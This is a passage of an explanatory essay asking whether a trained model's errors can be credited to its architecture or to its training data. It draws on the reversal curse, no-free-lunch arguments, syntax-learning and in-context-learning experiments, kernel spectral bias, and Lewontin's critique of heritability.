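# Whether architecture and training data can be separated as explanations of what a learning system does

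## What are architecture and training diet, and when is a question about them well posed?

A machine-learning system's behaviour depends on its architecture and its training diet. Its *architecture* is the structure its designers fix before training, which in a neural network includes the layers, their size and the connections between them. Its *training diet* is the data it learns from, including their amount, kind and order. When a system makes a mistake that people do not make, an engineer wants to know which of the two to change. A psychologist may want to know whether the mistake reveals a difference between machine and human minds, or only a difference in experience. Both are asking whether the architecture or the data caused the mistake. This question resembles the one about nature and nurture, and it can mean several things, which may have different answers.

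Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, make one well-studied mistake. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son.

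The researchers did not know exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on, so they also ran a test using training data they controlled. They trained GPT-3, an earlier model, a little further on facts about invented people, with thirty paraphrases of each fact. When the description always came before the name in training, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, the model never supplied the name from the description, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

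The training diet could be at fault, because many web pages start from Tom Cruise and mention his mother, but few start from his mother. The learner could also be at fault, because a model that predicts each token from the ones before it is trained to go from A to B, but not from B to A, when A comes first in the text. Berglund and colleagues suspected both causes, and later experiments support both.

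Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained small models from scratch on made-up family records. Kinship facts always appeared in one order, and accuracy on reversed questions fell far below accuracy on forward ones. Job facts appeared in both orders, and the gap nearly disappeared. This points to the diet as the cause of the gap, although the difference between job and kinship facts could also have affected the result. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, kept the facts fixed and changed the learner. Their synthetic task held back the reverse of 200 facts, and a standard left-to-right model recovered almost none of them. A model that could use the tokens on both sides of a gap, and that was trained to fill in missing tokens, recovered all 200.

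Newer systems still make the error, but less often. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, could answer direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had stored and reversed questions on 74%. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from nine percentage points to two.

### What goes into a trained model

A trained model M is the output of a procedure with at least five inputs:

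M = Train(A, J, O, s, D)

A is the architecture and D is the diet. J is the *objective*, the quantity that training is meant to reduce or increase, such as error in predicting the next word. O is the *optimiser*, the rule that adjusts the network's weights (the numbers attached to its connections) to improve the objective. s is the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random parts of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

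"Architecture or data?" covers only two of the five factors, and the others can matter a great deal. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same sentences and changed only the weight decay, an optimiser setting that shrinks the weights during training. Accuracy on reversed questions was 12% at the lowest setting they tried, 55% at an intermediate one and 33% at the highest. The seed seems to matter much less for this error. In the GPT-3 test, results varied by only about two percentage points across seeds and prompts.

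Experiments also tend to change two inputs at once. The successful model in the gap-filling experiment differed from the failing one in both its connections, which let it use context from both directions, and its objective. Coda-Forno and colleagues partly separated these two changes. They kept the two-way connections but never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. Accuracy dropped to 0%, so the connections alone did not fix the error.

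The objective alone may not explain the cure either, because the cure may also depend on how the network encodes position, which is part of its architecture. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) notes that hiding A in "A is B" teaches a network to recover A from a B on its right, but the reversed question puts B on the left. The paper shows that in a one-layer network, B adds α × Y to the score for A, where Y is the strength of the stored link from B to A and α is the weight the network gives to B's position. In the many networks that represent position only as the distance and direction between tokens, moving B changes α but not Y, so training on one order strengthens a link that the other order can use. If the network instead mixes a position code into each token's representation, the link itself generally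 depends on position. The proof covers only one layer, but results from larger gap-filling models were consistent with it.

### Inductive bias, counted

Data alone cannot explain a generalisation, and an example from *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates why. The task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it reeks. These three yes/no features give 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A rule labels each kind "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

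Suppose the learner has tried six of the eight kinds and none was tasty. The only kinds left are the hot, bright bowls, with and without the smell. Of the 256 rules, 252 conflict with what the learner has seen. Four survive:

| Untried bowl | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, bright, no smell | not tasty | not tasty | tasty | tasty |
| Hot, bright, reeking | not tasty | tasty | not tasty | tasty |

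For each untried bowl, two of the four remaining rules predict one label and two predict the other. A learner that always repeats the most common label so far will pick Rule 1, while one that looks for a combination of all three features will pick Rule 2. Both rules fit the six observations but disagree about the reeking bowl. More data of the same sort would not solve this problem until the learner had seen every case. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 cases. After the learner has seen 1,000 of them, more than 16 million rules still fit, and they split evenly on each of the remaining 24 cases.

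A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give another example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Told that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string, one learner guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, because both strings follow the number line. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3", because it shares more characters with the original. Bayesians express such preferences as a *prior*, the probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data. If the prior gives all 256 rules the same probability, the odds for each untried bowl stay at fifty-fifty, however many others the learner has tasted.

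Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner that chooses between hypotheses only by whether they fit its examples cannot classify anything it has not already seen. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert proved what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms, each beats the other on equally many possible targets. This holds even when one uses cross-validation to pick the method that does best on held-out data and the other picks the method that does worst.

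The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Every possible target counts equally.
- Only errors on unseen cases count.
- Each prediction is simply right or wrong. With squared error, as Wolpert (1995) noted in an earlier version, some algorithms do come out ahead of others.
- A learner is a fixed rule that takes in data and nothing else.

Critics have disputed most of these. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the objection that weighting all targets equally amounts to describing a world in which learning is impossible, so all learners should be expected to tie there. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) argues that a related theorem of Wolpert's applies only where training and test data come from distributions that do not overlap, and that this situation has limited relevance to machine learning. These objections are good reasons not to conclude that all algorithms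 are equally sensible, but they do not affect the oatmeal example. Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept the weaker conclusion that any learner that takes only data must have an inductive bias. They add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that the user chooses, and that one can judge such an algorithm relative to the model. This is a helpful way to think about architecture because it treats the designer's choice as a separate input.

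Inductive bias comes from the optimiser as well as the architecture, as the reversal curse demonstrates. Ma and colleagues taught a model with a billion weights a hundred invented marriages, each in one order only, and it answered none of the reversed questions. They then added sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on reversed questions rose to about 50%, even though these sentences contain no information about who married whom.

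Their proof for a one-layer network suggests why. Many settings of the weights reproduce the training sentences perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual optimiser, repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error, and it tends towards the setting that is smallest by a certain measure. When the network is trained on one-way facts alone, that setting gives every possible wife the same score, but adding the empty-looking sentences changes it to one that scores the right wife highest. The proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", which is the sort of thing a network learns from earlier training. So even here the result depends on the data, the optimiser and some knowledge the network already had.

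### Ingredients that fit neither box

The *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into tokens, is hard to classify as either architecture or training diet. Designers freeze it before training, as they do the architecture, but they usually derive it from the statistics of a body of text. Leading models famously insisted that "strawberry" contains two Rs, and many people blame the tokeniser, because it gives the network chunks of words rather than letters. Rabe (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, argues that a model can learn spelling from enough data, but inefficiently. He also built spelling into the network's representation of each token, which let it reach the same performance with about 8% less data and computation. Changing either the training data or the architecture can therefore help. Blaming the tokeniser may be too simple, though, because *CharBench* (2025)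 found that the number of tokens in a word is only weakly related to accuracy on letter-level tasks. The tokeniser's role is clearer for typing errors. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenisers that keep whole words together tend to cope worse with noise, since one wrong letter can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of examples to the diet, such as mirror images of photographs. The copies are data, but they also reflect a designer's belief that left and right do not matter, which an engineer could instead build into the network. One of the fixes that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested is even harder to classify. It keeps the left-to-right network unchanged but presents each passage twice, first with tokens missing and then complete, and counts errors only on the complete copy. Reversed accuracy on the synthetic task rose from near zero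 to 99.5%. The fix changed both the text and the part of it that the model had to predict, so it could equally be called a new diet or a new objective.

It is safer to list the objective separately from both architecture and diet. People often group it with the architecture because designers choose both, but it also determines which parts of the data are inputs and which are targets, and changing it can change what a learner gets from the same text. Data order is part of the diet by definition, though in practice the random seed often determines it.

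Starting weights are the hardest part to classify as architecture or training diet. A network can start with random weights or with weights from earlier training, and Griffiths and colleagues observe that a pretrained network can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from one trained from scratch. Inherited weights act like built-in structure during the new round of training, but they are largely the effect of earlier data. For example, the GPT-3 model that failed on invented celebrities had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

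The same problem weakens some comparisons between learners. After their synthetic task, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared two pretrained models: BERT-Large, which fills in gaps in text and has 340 million weights, and Gemma 3, which predicts text from left to right and has four billion. BERT scored 86.4% on reversed facts about fictional celebrities and Gemma scored close to zero, but the two models differ in size, connections, training objective and pretraining data. The synthetic task, for which the models were trained from scratch, therefore provides better evidence.

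An experimenter can classify these ingredients as architecture, as diet or as separate factors. They have to decide this before comparing the effects of architecture and diet, because the classification can change the conclusion.

### Three things "well posed" could mean

Someone who asks "architecture or data?" may want to know whether an experimenter can change either the network or the training diet while holding the other fixed, and observe the effect. It seems fairly clear that this can be done for the reversal curse. Zhu and colleagues gave the same family records to a left-to-right model and a gap-filling one, and only the left-to-right model showed a difference between forward and reversed questions, though the swap also changed the objective. Researchers have run similar swaps to find out why some image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

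The questioner may instead make a stronger demand, to know how much of the error is due to architecture and how much to data. Presenting facts in both orders nearly closes the gap for a left-to-right model. Switching to a gap-filling model closes it for facts presented in one order. Either change is enough on its own, so crediting each with the reduction it produces gives shares that add up to far more than 100%. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of changing the data depends on the architecture, and vice versa.

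The remaining possibility is a comparison with people. The claim that a machine errs because of its architecture, where a human would not, is a *same-diet counterfactual*, a claim about what a machine or a human would do if it had received the other's experience. Berglund and colleagues observe that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. That seems right, though they leave open whether humans suffer from some form of the reversal curse. But the person has also had years of conversation in which facts come up in either order, and has a body, episodic memory and reasons to care about the answer. GPT-3 had none of these, though it had far more text.

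A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An engineer with two networks and two bodies of text can train all four combinations and still be unable to say meaningfully what percentage of the result is due to architecture and what percentage to training diet. Even clean results from all four would not help with the comparison to a child, because nobody can give a child the same training diet as GPT-3.

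## If architecture decides what data teach, can the two still be told apart?

There is a good argument that the same text contributes differently to two networks trained on it, although the engineer who trains them assumes otherwise. Different learners learn different things from the same data, so the phrase "what the data teach" has no meaning until someone names a learner. On this view, people who blame a mistake on the data are unknowingly making a claim about the architecture too.

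Any finite set of examples fits many rules, as the oatmeal example showed, and the learner's inductive bias picks one of them. We can observe that bias only by giving the learner data and watching what it does with the cases the data leave open. If data teach nothing without a bias, and a bias shows up only through data, perhaps the two were never separate.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defended a version of this view in the comments on his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A reader had suggested that image classifiers rely on texture because of their data, since engineers crop the training images so tightly that no consistent shape remains. Hubinger doubted that it was meaningful to say that either data or inductive bias mattered "more". "They are both absolutely essential," he wrote, and if you fix only one of them, "you can learn essentially any algorithm". He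 meant inductive bias in general, not only architecture.

His last claim is testable, at least on a small scale. If he is right, changing either the learner or the data while keeping the other fixed should change the outcome.

### One set of sentences, two rules

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran both tests. They trained networks to turn English statements into questions, so that "The newts do see my yak" became "Do the newts see my yak?" Two rules produce this result. One moves the main verb's auxiliary (the helping verb, here "do"), and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training questions never had a subject with a relative clause, so both rules always gave the same answer.

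The rules turn "The newts who don't fly do see my yak" into different questions. Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Do the newts who don't fly see my yak?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't the newts who fly do see my yak?", which is ungrammatical. The researchers tested the trained networks on sentences like this.

All the networks read the sentence one word at a time. They differed in their recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word, and in their attention, which lets a network look back over the whole input as it writes its answer. Attention by content uses what is at each position to choose where to look, and attention by location does not. The researchers trained each combination with 100 random seeds. The table gives the share of test sentences on which the median network moved the main verb's auxiliary.

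| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the basic task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With the same training set throughout, scores ranged from 1% to 78%. GRUs and LSTMs behaved very differently, though engineers often treat them as interchangeable. A small technical difference seems to be part of the reason. A GRU squashes the values in its memory into the range from −1 to 1, while an LSTM lets one set of values grow without limit, which makes counting word positions easier. When McCoy and colleagues added squashing to the LSTM with attention by location, its score rose from 5% to 43%. Removing squashing from the matching GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

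Even knowing the architecture is not always enough to predict what a system will do. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored from 17% to 90%, depending only on the random seed.

The researchers then kept the networks and changed the data. They made two training sets that included questions formed from sentences that distinguish the two rules. In one set these questions followed the main-verb rule, and in the other they followed the first-auxiliary rule. The researchers trained two types of network on each set, ordinary GRUs without attention and tree-structured GRUs, which process a sentence along its grammatical tree. When trained on the original, ambiguous set, the ordinary GRUs had moved the main verb's auxiliary 1% of the time and the tree-structured GRUs 99%. When trained on either new set, both types followed that set's rule 100% of the time.

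These results support Hubinger's claim, but the size of the architecture's influence depended on the data. The networks disagreed completely when the training sentences fit more than one rule, and the disagreement disappeared when the sentences fit only one. McCoy and colleagues made the training set ambiguous to expose the networks' biases, so the table does not estimate how much architecture matters in general.

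Another task shows that a network's bias can also depend on the data. The networks had to change past-tense sentences to the present, turning "my zebra by the yaks swam" into "my zebra by the yaks swims". The training set again fit two rules, one making the verb agree with its subject and the other with the nearest noun. The GRU with attention by location, which had used the main-verb rule on 78% of questions, got the verb right 0% of the time. Judging by the questions alone, someone might have said that this network was biased towards grammatical structure. Among the networks tested, only the fully tree-structured one chose the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 94% on tense.

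Earlier training can also create this kind of bias. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) cites follow-up work which found that pretraining leads similar networks to prefer structural rules.

### Learning from the prompt

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It became prominent when transformers, the attention-based networks behind most modern language models, replaced recurrent networks, so the new architecture was an obvious explanation. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) suspected that the statistics of natural language mattered too.

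They tested this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then one more drawing for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, which the researchers called "bursty", the character in question also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could copy the label from there instead. (A second character appeared three times as well, to stop the network from simply repeating the most common label.)

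To find out which method a network had learned, the researchers showed it four drawings of each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels assigned at random. Memorised labels don't help here, and guessing is right 50% of the time.

The transformer learned in context only when the data had certain properties. It did better as the share of bursty sequences rose and, with that share at 90%, as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. Natural language has similar properties, since words tend to occur in clusters and most are rare.

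Chan and colleagues then kept 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences but replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network or an LSTM of the same depth, layer size and number of weights. They tried many training settings, but no recurrent network beat chance. The recurrent networks were also worse at memorising labels, so a bias towards memorising can't be the only explanation. Chan and colleagues concluded that "architecture and data are both key".

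Later work weakened the claim about recurrent networks. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, repeated the experiment with thirteen architectures and 1,512 training runs. The three recurrent architectures still failed on average, but in the best runs all three learned in context when at least 90% of the sequences were bursty, and the GRU did so at 50%. Only LightConv, a convolutional network that combines nearby inputs using fixed weights, never learned in context. Lee and colleagues attributed the recurrent networks' successes to lucky training settings. Even so, the successes show that recurrent networks can learn this task in context, though they rarely do.

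Architecture also affected how bursty the data had to be for a model to learn in context. A transformer with Llama 2's design already showed a strong tendency to do so when 50% of the sequences were bursty, while one with GPT-2's design showed it consistently only at 90%. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the two designs encode position. Without any bursty sequences, none of the thirteen architectures learned in context.

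Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found the same pattern in a much simpler network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain stack of fully connected layers without attention or recurrence. In one task, the prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs linked by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. The hidden rules used in training came from a pool of k rules. Every architecture they tried memorised the pool when k was small and worked out the rule from the prompt when k was large. Transformers switched at a somewhat smaller k than MLPs.

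With the same amount of computation, the MLPs did about as well as transformers, though the plain version failed on this task when the prompt held more than 26 examples. *MLP-Mixer*, a variant that alternates MLPs across different dimensions of the input, did not. Recurrent networks can also do this kind of task. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that they can learn the same solution as a simplified form of attention.

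These are toy problems, and Tong and Pehlevan say it is unclear how MLPs would compare with transformers on real tasks at scale. The studies also used different controls, as Chan and colleagues matched the number of weights while Tong and Pehlevan matched computation. Even so, I expect "architecture and data are both key" to hold up better as a claim about how easily a network learns in context than about which networks can do it at all.

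### A bias that depends on the data

Mathematical work on very wide networks suggests that the data can partly determine a network's bias. The bias in the question-forming experiment may therefore have come partly from the data, though it is natural to think that the network already had it and the data only revealed it.

When a network's layers are extremely wide and its starting weights are suitably random, training it by gradient descent is equivalent to *kernel regression*, a simpler method that can be analysed exactly. A *kernel* K(x, x′) is a function that measures how closely the learner links two inputs, x and x′. When K(x, x′) is large, a training example at x′ has a large effect on the prediction at x. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine K, regardless of the training data.

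Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, worked out which functions such a learner can learn from the fewest examples. The answer comes from solving this equation:

∫ p(x′) K(x, x′) φₙ(x′) dx′ = ηₙ φₙ(x)

Here p(x′) is the input distribution, which describes how common each input is in the data. Each solution φₙ is an *eigenfunction* of the kernel, ηₙ is its *eigenvalue*, and n = 1, 2, 3, … labels the solutions. The left-hand side takes a function and replaces its value at x with a weighted sum of its values everywhere. An input x′ gets more weight if it is common and if the kernel links it closely to x. This changes the shape of most functions, but it only scales an eigenfunction by the factor ηₙ.

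The learner builds its predictions by adding eigenfunctions together in different amounts. Let Eₙ be the error that remains on the part of the target function that φₙ contributes, as a fraction of the error before training. Canatar and colleagues show that, when the labels contain no noise,

if η₁ > η₂, then E₁ < E₂

for any given number of examples. In other words, the learner gets the parts with large eigenvalues right first. This ordering is its inductive bias. A target made mostly of leading eigenfunctions needs few examples, and a target made of later ones needs many.

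But the integral also contains the input distribution p. If some inputs become more common in the data, the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues generally change, even if K stays the same.

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, solved an example in which every input is a point on a circle. For two points at angles x and z, no more than half a circle apart, the kernel of their two-layer network is

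K(x, z) = (1/4π) (cos(x − z) + 1) (π − |x − z|)

If the data are spread evenly around the circle, the eigenfunctions are ordinary waves. Slow waves generally have larger eigenvalues than fast ones, so the network learns gradual trends before fine detail. Suppose instead that the circle has several regions, and that the density of data in region j is a constant pⱼ. Inside that region, each eigenfunction has the form

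f(x) = aⱼ cos(q √pⱼ x / Z + bⱼ)

The whole number q identifies the wave, and Z is a constant that depends on the density around the whole circle. The numbers aⱼ and bⱼ set the wave's height and shift it sideways so that the pieces join smoothly. The wave's frequency in each region is proportional to √pⱼ, so if one region has four times the data density of another, the same eigenfunction oscillates twice as fast there.

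The density of the data affects which patterns are easy to learn. Basri and colleagues found, partly by proof and partly by experiment, that the number of training steps needed to learn a wave of frequency κ near a point x grows roughly as κ²/p(x), where p(x) is the density of the training data at x. With evenly spread data, doubling the frequency makes learning take four times as long. If the higher-frequency wave lies where the data are four times as dense, it takes no longer to learn than the lower-frequency one. This makes it harder to avoid fitting noise by stopping training early, because by the time the network has learned a low-frequency trend where data are sparse, it may already have fitted high-frequency noise where they are dense.

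Even for a fixed network, the claim that "it learns low frequencies first" needs a qualification about both the data and the training objective. Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022) showed in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* that changing how error is measured can strengthen, weaken or reverse the bias toward low frequencies.

Critics of the kernel model object that it requires unrealistically wide networks, and Basri and colleagues acknowledge evidence that it performs somewhat worse than ordinary networks. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes in response to the data during training. This makes the exact equations less reliable, but it means the data can also influence the bias by changing the kernel.

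### Acting together and varying separately

Architecture and data, then, seem to produce their effects jointly. That doesn't rule out varying them independently. A plant needs both water and light, but a gardener can give it more water without giving it more light.

The evidence for the inseparability argument comes from studies that varied one factor at a time. McCoy and colleagues changed the network while keeping the sentences fixed, then did the reverse. Basri and colleagues kept K fixed and changed p, which was possible because K and p enter the equation separately. Hubinger's remark about fixing only one factor also depends on being able to fix one. If architecture and data could not vary independently, nobody could have discovered that different learners learn different things from the same data.

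The argument is persuasive partly because it uses "data" in two senses. One is the training set, a list of sentences or images. Anyone can check that two networks received the same list without knowing anything about either network. The other is what a network learns from the list, which depends on the network and so can't be described without specifying one.

A harder case arises when an architecture needs its own kind of data. McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured networks received the correct grammatical tree for every sentence, which the ordinary networks did not, so the comparison between them changed the diet along with the architecture. The researchers separated the two with a pair of extra experiments. They gave the ordinary GRU the correct trees, written into the sentences as brackets, and they gave the tree-structured GRU incorrect trees that always branched to the right. The share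 of questions in which the median network moved the main verb's auxiliary was:

| Network | Without correct trees | With correct trees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRU | 1% | 35% |
| Tree-structured GRU | 5% | 99% |

On the tense task, the ordinary GRU scored 4% without the trees and 0% with them, while the tree-structured one scored 7% and 94%. Neither the correct trees nor the tree-structured network helped much without the other. This is a very strong interaction, and the researchers could see it only because they tested all four combinations. Whether anyone can divide the tree-structured network's high score into a share for each factor is a separate problem. The separation was also imperfect, because the brackets made the sentences much longer and the researchers had to let the networks trained on them go longer without improving before stopping training.

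An architecture can also carry information from data that the network has never seen, because designers keep the architectures that work on the data they care about. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately put such information into an architecture in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They replaced the activation functions in small transformers with curves tuned on a particular dataset. Activation functions are the simple curves that a network applies to the signals passing through it. They then froze the tuned curves, which took only 128 numbers to describe, and trained new networks with them on the same dataset or a different one.

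Across more than 6,000 models and seven datasets, networks almost always beat the standard design when their curves were tuned on the dataset they were training on. Curves tuned on ordinary language generally helped with code too, but curves tuned on mathematics made networks worse than standard ones at both language and code. When the researchers tuned the curves on text with its tokens shuffled, the results were very poor. The useful curves must therefore have captured some structure in the data beyond how often each token occurs.

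These architectures were partly a product of data, but an experimenter can still vary architecture and data separately. Once Teney and colleagues had frozen the curves, they could pair any set of them with any dataset, which is how they found out which pairs worked well. The models had at most 120 million weights, so the size of the gains may not carry over to large language models, but being able to pair an architecture with new data doesn't depend on model size.

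The version of the inseparability claim that survives is that a complete description of what a system learns must name both the learner and the data, and often the objective and the seed. "These sentences teach the first-auxiliary rule" is incomplete because it is true of an ordinary GRU but false of a tree-structured one. "This network is biased towards grammatical structure" is also incomplete, because a GRU can look biased that way when it forms questions but not when it changes tenses.

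How much this matters varies from case to case. None of Lee and colleagues' thirteen architectures learned in context without bursty data, so one can describe the effect of removing the bursts without specifying which of the thirteen one means. Some limits also seem to belong to an architecture across a range of data. Tong and Pehlevan's plain MLP did no better on long regression prompts than always guessing zero, even when trained on prompts of that length. "Essentially any algorithm" is therefore too strong for real networks, since changing the training data will not always make up for what an architecture lacks.

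## Can one result be divided into a share for architecture and a share for data?

McCoy and colleagues' tree-structured network, given the correct trees, scored 98 points higher on forming questions than an ordinary network without them. Changing only the network raised the score by 4 points, and supplying only the trees raised it by 34. The other 60 points appeared only when the researchers did both, so there is no obvious reason to credit them to either the network or the trees.

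Biologists and philosophers have argued about the same problem for decades, because genes and environments also produce their effects together. Much of what they have worked out applies to trained networks. But engineers don't face one of the main difficulties, that nobody can raise the same child twice, because they can train the same network as many times as their budget allows.

### Bricks, mortar and variance

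In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can compare their work by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man lays all the bricks and his partner only makes the mortar, comparing the volumes of the two materials is absurd. He thought it just as absurd to say that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his environment.

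Geneticists usually avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic differences, rather than trying to divide up any one person's height. The answer is the trait's *heritability*, a number between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it comes from a statistical method called the *analysis of variance*. Lewontin was writing during a bitter dispute over the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had used the high heritability of IQ to argue that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans was genetic. Lewontin objected that the method does not measure what people think it measures.

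Suppose, for example, that two image classifiers, A and B, have different architectures, and a researcher trains each separately on the same two datasets. She then shows them pictures in which the shape suggests one answer and the texture another, and records how often each trained network chooses the answer suggested by shape.

| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
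| Architecture B | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Average | 25% | 60% | 42.5% |

Each row is what biologists call a *norm of reaction*, a table or curve showing what one genotype, or here one architecture, becomes in each environment. The analysis of variance splits each score's distance from the overall average into parts. In Lewontin's notation,

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Y is the score of one network and m is the average of all the scores. G, which stands for genotype in the original, is the average for that network's architecture, and E, for environment, is the average for its diet. GE is the interaction, which is whatever remains after accounting for G and E. Random variation, such as the effect of the seed, is e, which this example ignores. For architecture A on diet 2, the equation is 37.5 = 7.5 + 17.5 + 12.5.

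We can turn these parts into shares by squaring them and adding up the squares over all four networks. The sum for architecture is 2 × [(50 − 42.5)² + (35 − 42.5)²] = 225. The sum is 1,225 for diet and 625 for interaction, so diet accounts for 59% of the variation and architecture for 11%.

Now suppose the researcher had used a near copy of diet 2 instead of diet 1, and that A scored 75% and B scored 35% on the copy.

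| Source of variation | Diets 1 and 2 | Diet 2 and its near copy |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 225 (11%) | 1,600 (98%) |
| Diet | 1,225 (59%) | 25 (2%) |
| Interaction | 625 (30%) | 0 (0%) |

Architecture now accounts for nearly all the variation, although neither network has changed, because the training sets differ less. Lewontin called the analysis of variance a *local* analysis because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population.

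The shares can also change with how often each diet is used. If developers trained four-fifths of their networks on diet 1 and the rest on diet 2, A and B would both average 32%, and architecture's share would be zero. But switching from B to A would still lower the score by 10 points on diet 1 and raise it by 40 on diet 2.

Giving every network the same architecture can increase the variation in scores. In the original table, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is about 519. If everyone switched to architecture A, half the networks would score 20% and half 80%, and the variance would rise to 900. Architecture's share is therefore not the variation that would disappear if everyone used the same architecture. Jensen explained genetic variance in roughly this way, and Lewontin showed that the explanation was wrong.

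Even when architecture gets a large share, changing the diet can have a large effect. Lewontin noted that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0 and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. This is why doctors can treat some inherited metabolic disorders. In the second analysis, diet gets a share of 2%, but training architecture A on diet 1 would lower its score to 20%.

### When the effects add up

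Lewontin allowed one exception, when the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment. The effects are then *additive*, and the analysis of variance reveals something general about the causes. The effects are additive for diet 2 and its near copy. Replacing B with A adds 40 points on either diet, and replacing the near copy with diet 2 adds 5 points for either network. If the diets became more varied, the percentages would change, but the 40 and the 5 would not, provided the effects remained additive.

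That last condition is hard to check from a narrow range of cases. The interaction between architecture and the two similar diets is exactly zero, so a researcher who had seen only those might reasonably conclude that architecture and diet don't interact, although testing Diet 1 would show that they do. Lewontin warned against this inference in biology and showed that the problem occurs in real data. When he plotted the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, many of the curves crossed, so the genotype that did best at one temperature did worse at another.

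He concluded that biologists should "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities". Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, thinks that goes too far. He agrees that nobody can divide one person's weight into kilograms from genes and kilograms from environment, but argues that a heritability above zero is still evidence that genetic differences cause some of the differences between people. He sees heritability estimates as similar in many ways to the evidence on smoking. We accept that smoking causes cancer partly because the two are correlated in large samples, even after researchers control for other factors.

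Egeland's defence seems right for his modest claim, and he sets aside cases with large interactions. Architecture's 11% share in the first analysis correctly indicates that architecture matters. But the reverse inference fails, because a factor with a share of zero can still have a 40-point effect, as the case of the unevenly used diets shows. We also can't predict from a share of 98% what an untried diet would do.

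### Contributing and making a difference

Physicists can divide an effect among its causes without this trouble, and Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988, reprinted 1994) explains why. When gravity and electricity both act on a particle, one can calculate the acceleration that each would produce alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. Gravity's contribution to the acceleration is therefore the same as the difference gravity made to it.

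A cause can be wholly responsible for a result and still make no difference to whether it happens. Suppose Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have shot him if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot did all the killing, but Moriarty would have died without it. The case would be similar if an engineer applied both cures for the reversal curse, a gap-filling model and facts in both orders, since undoing either one alone should make little difference.

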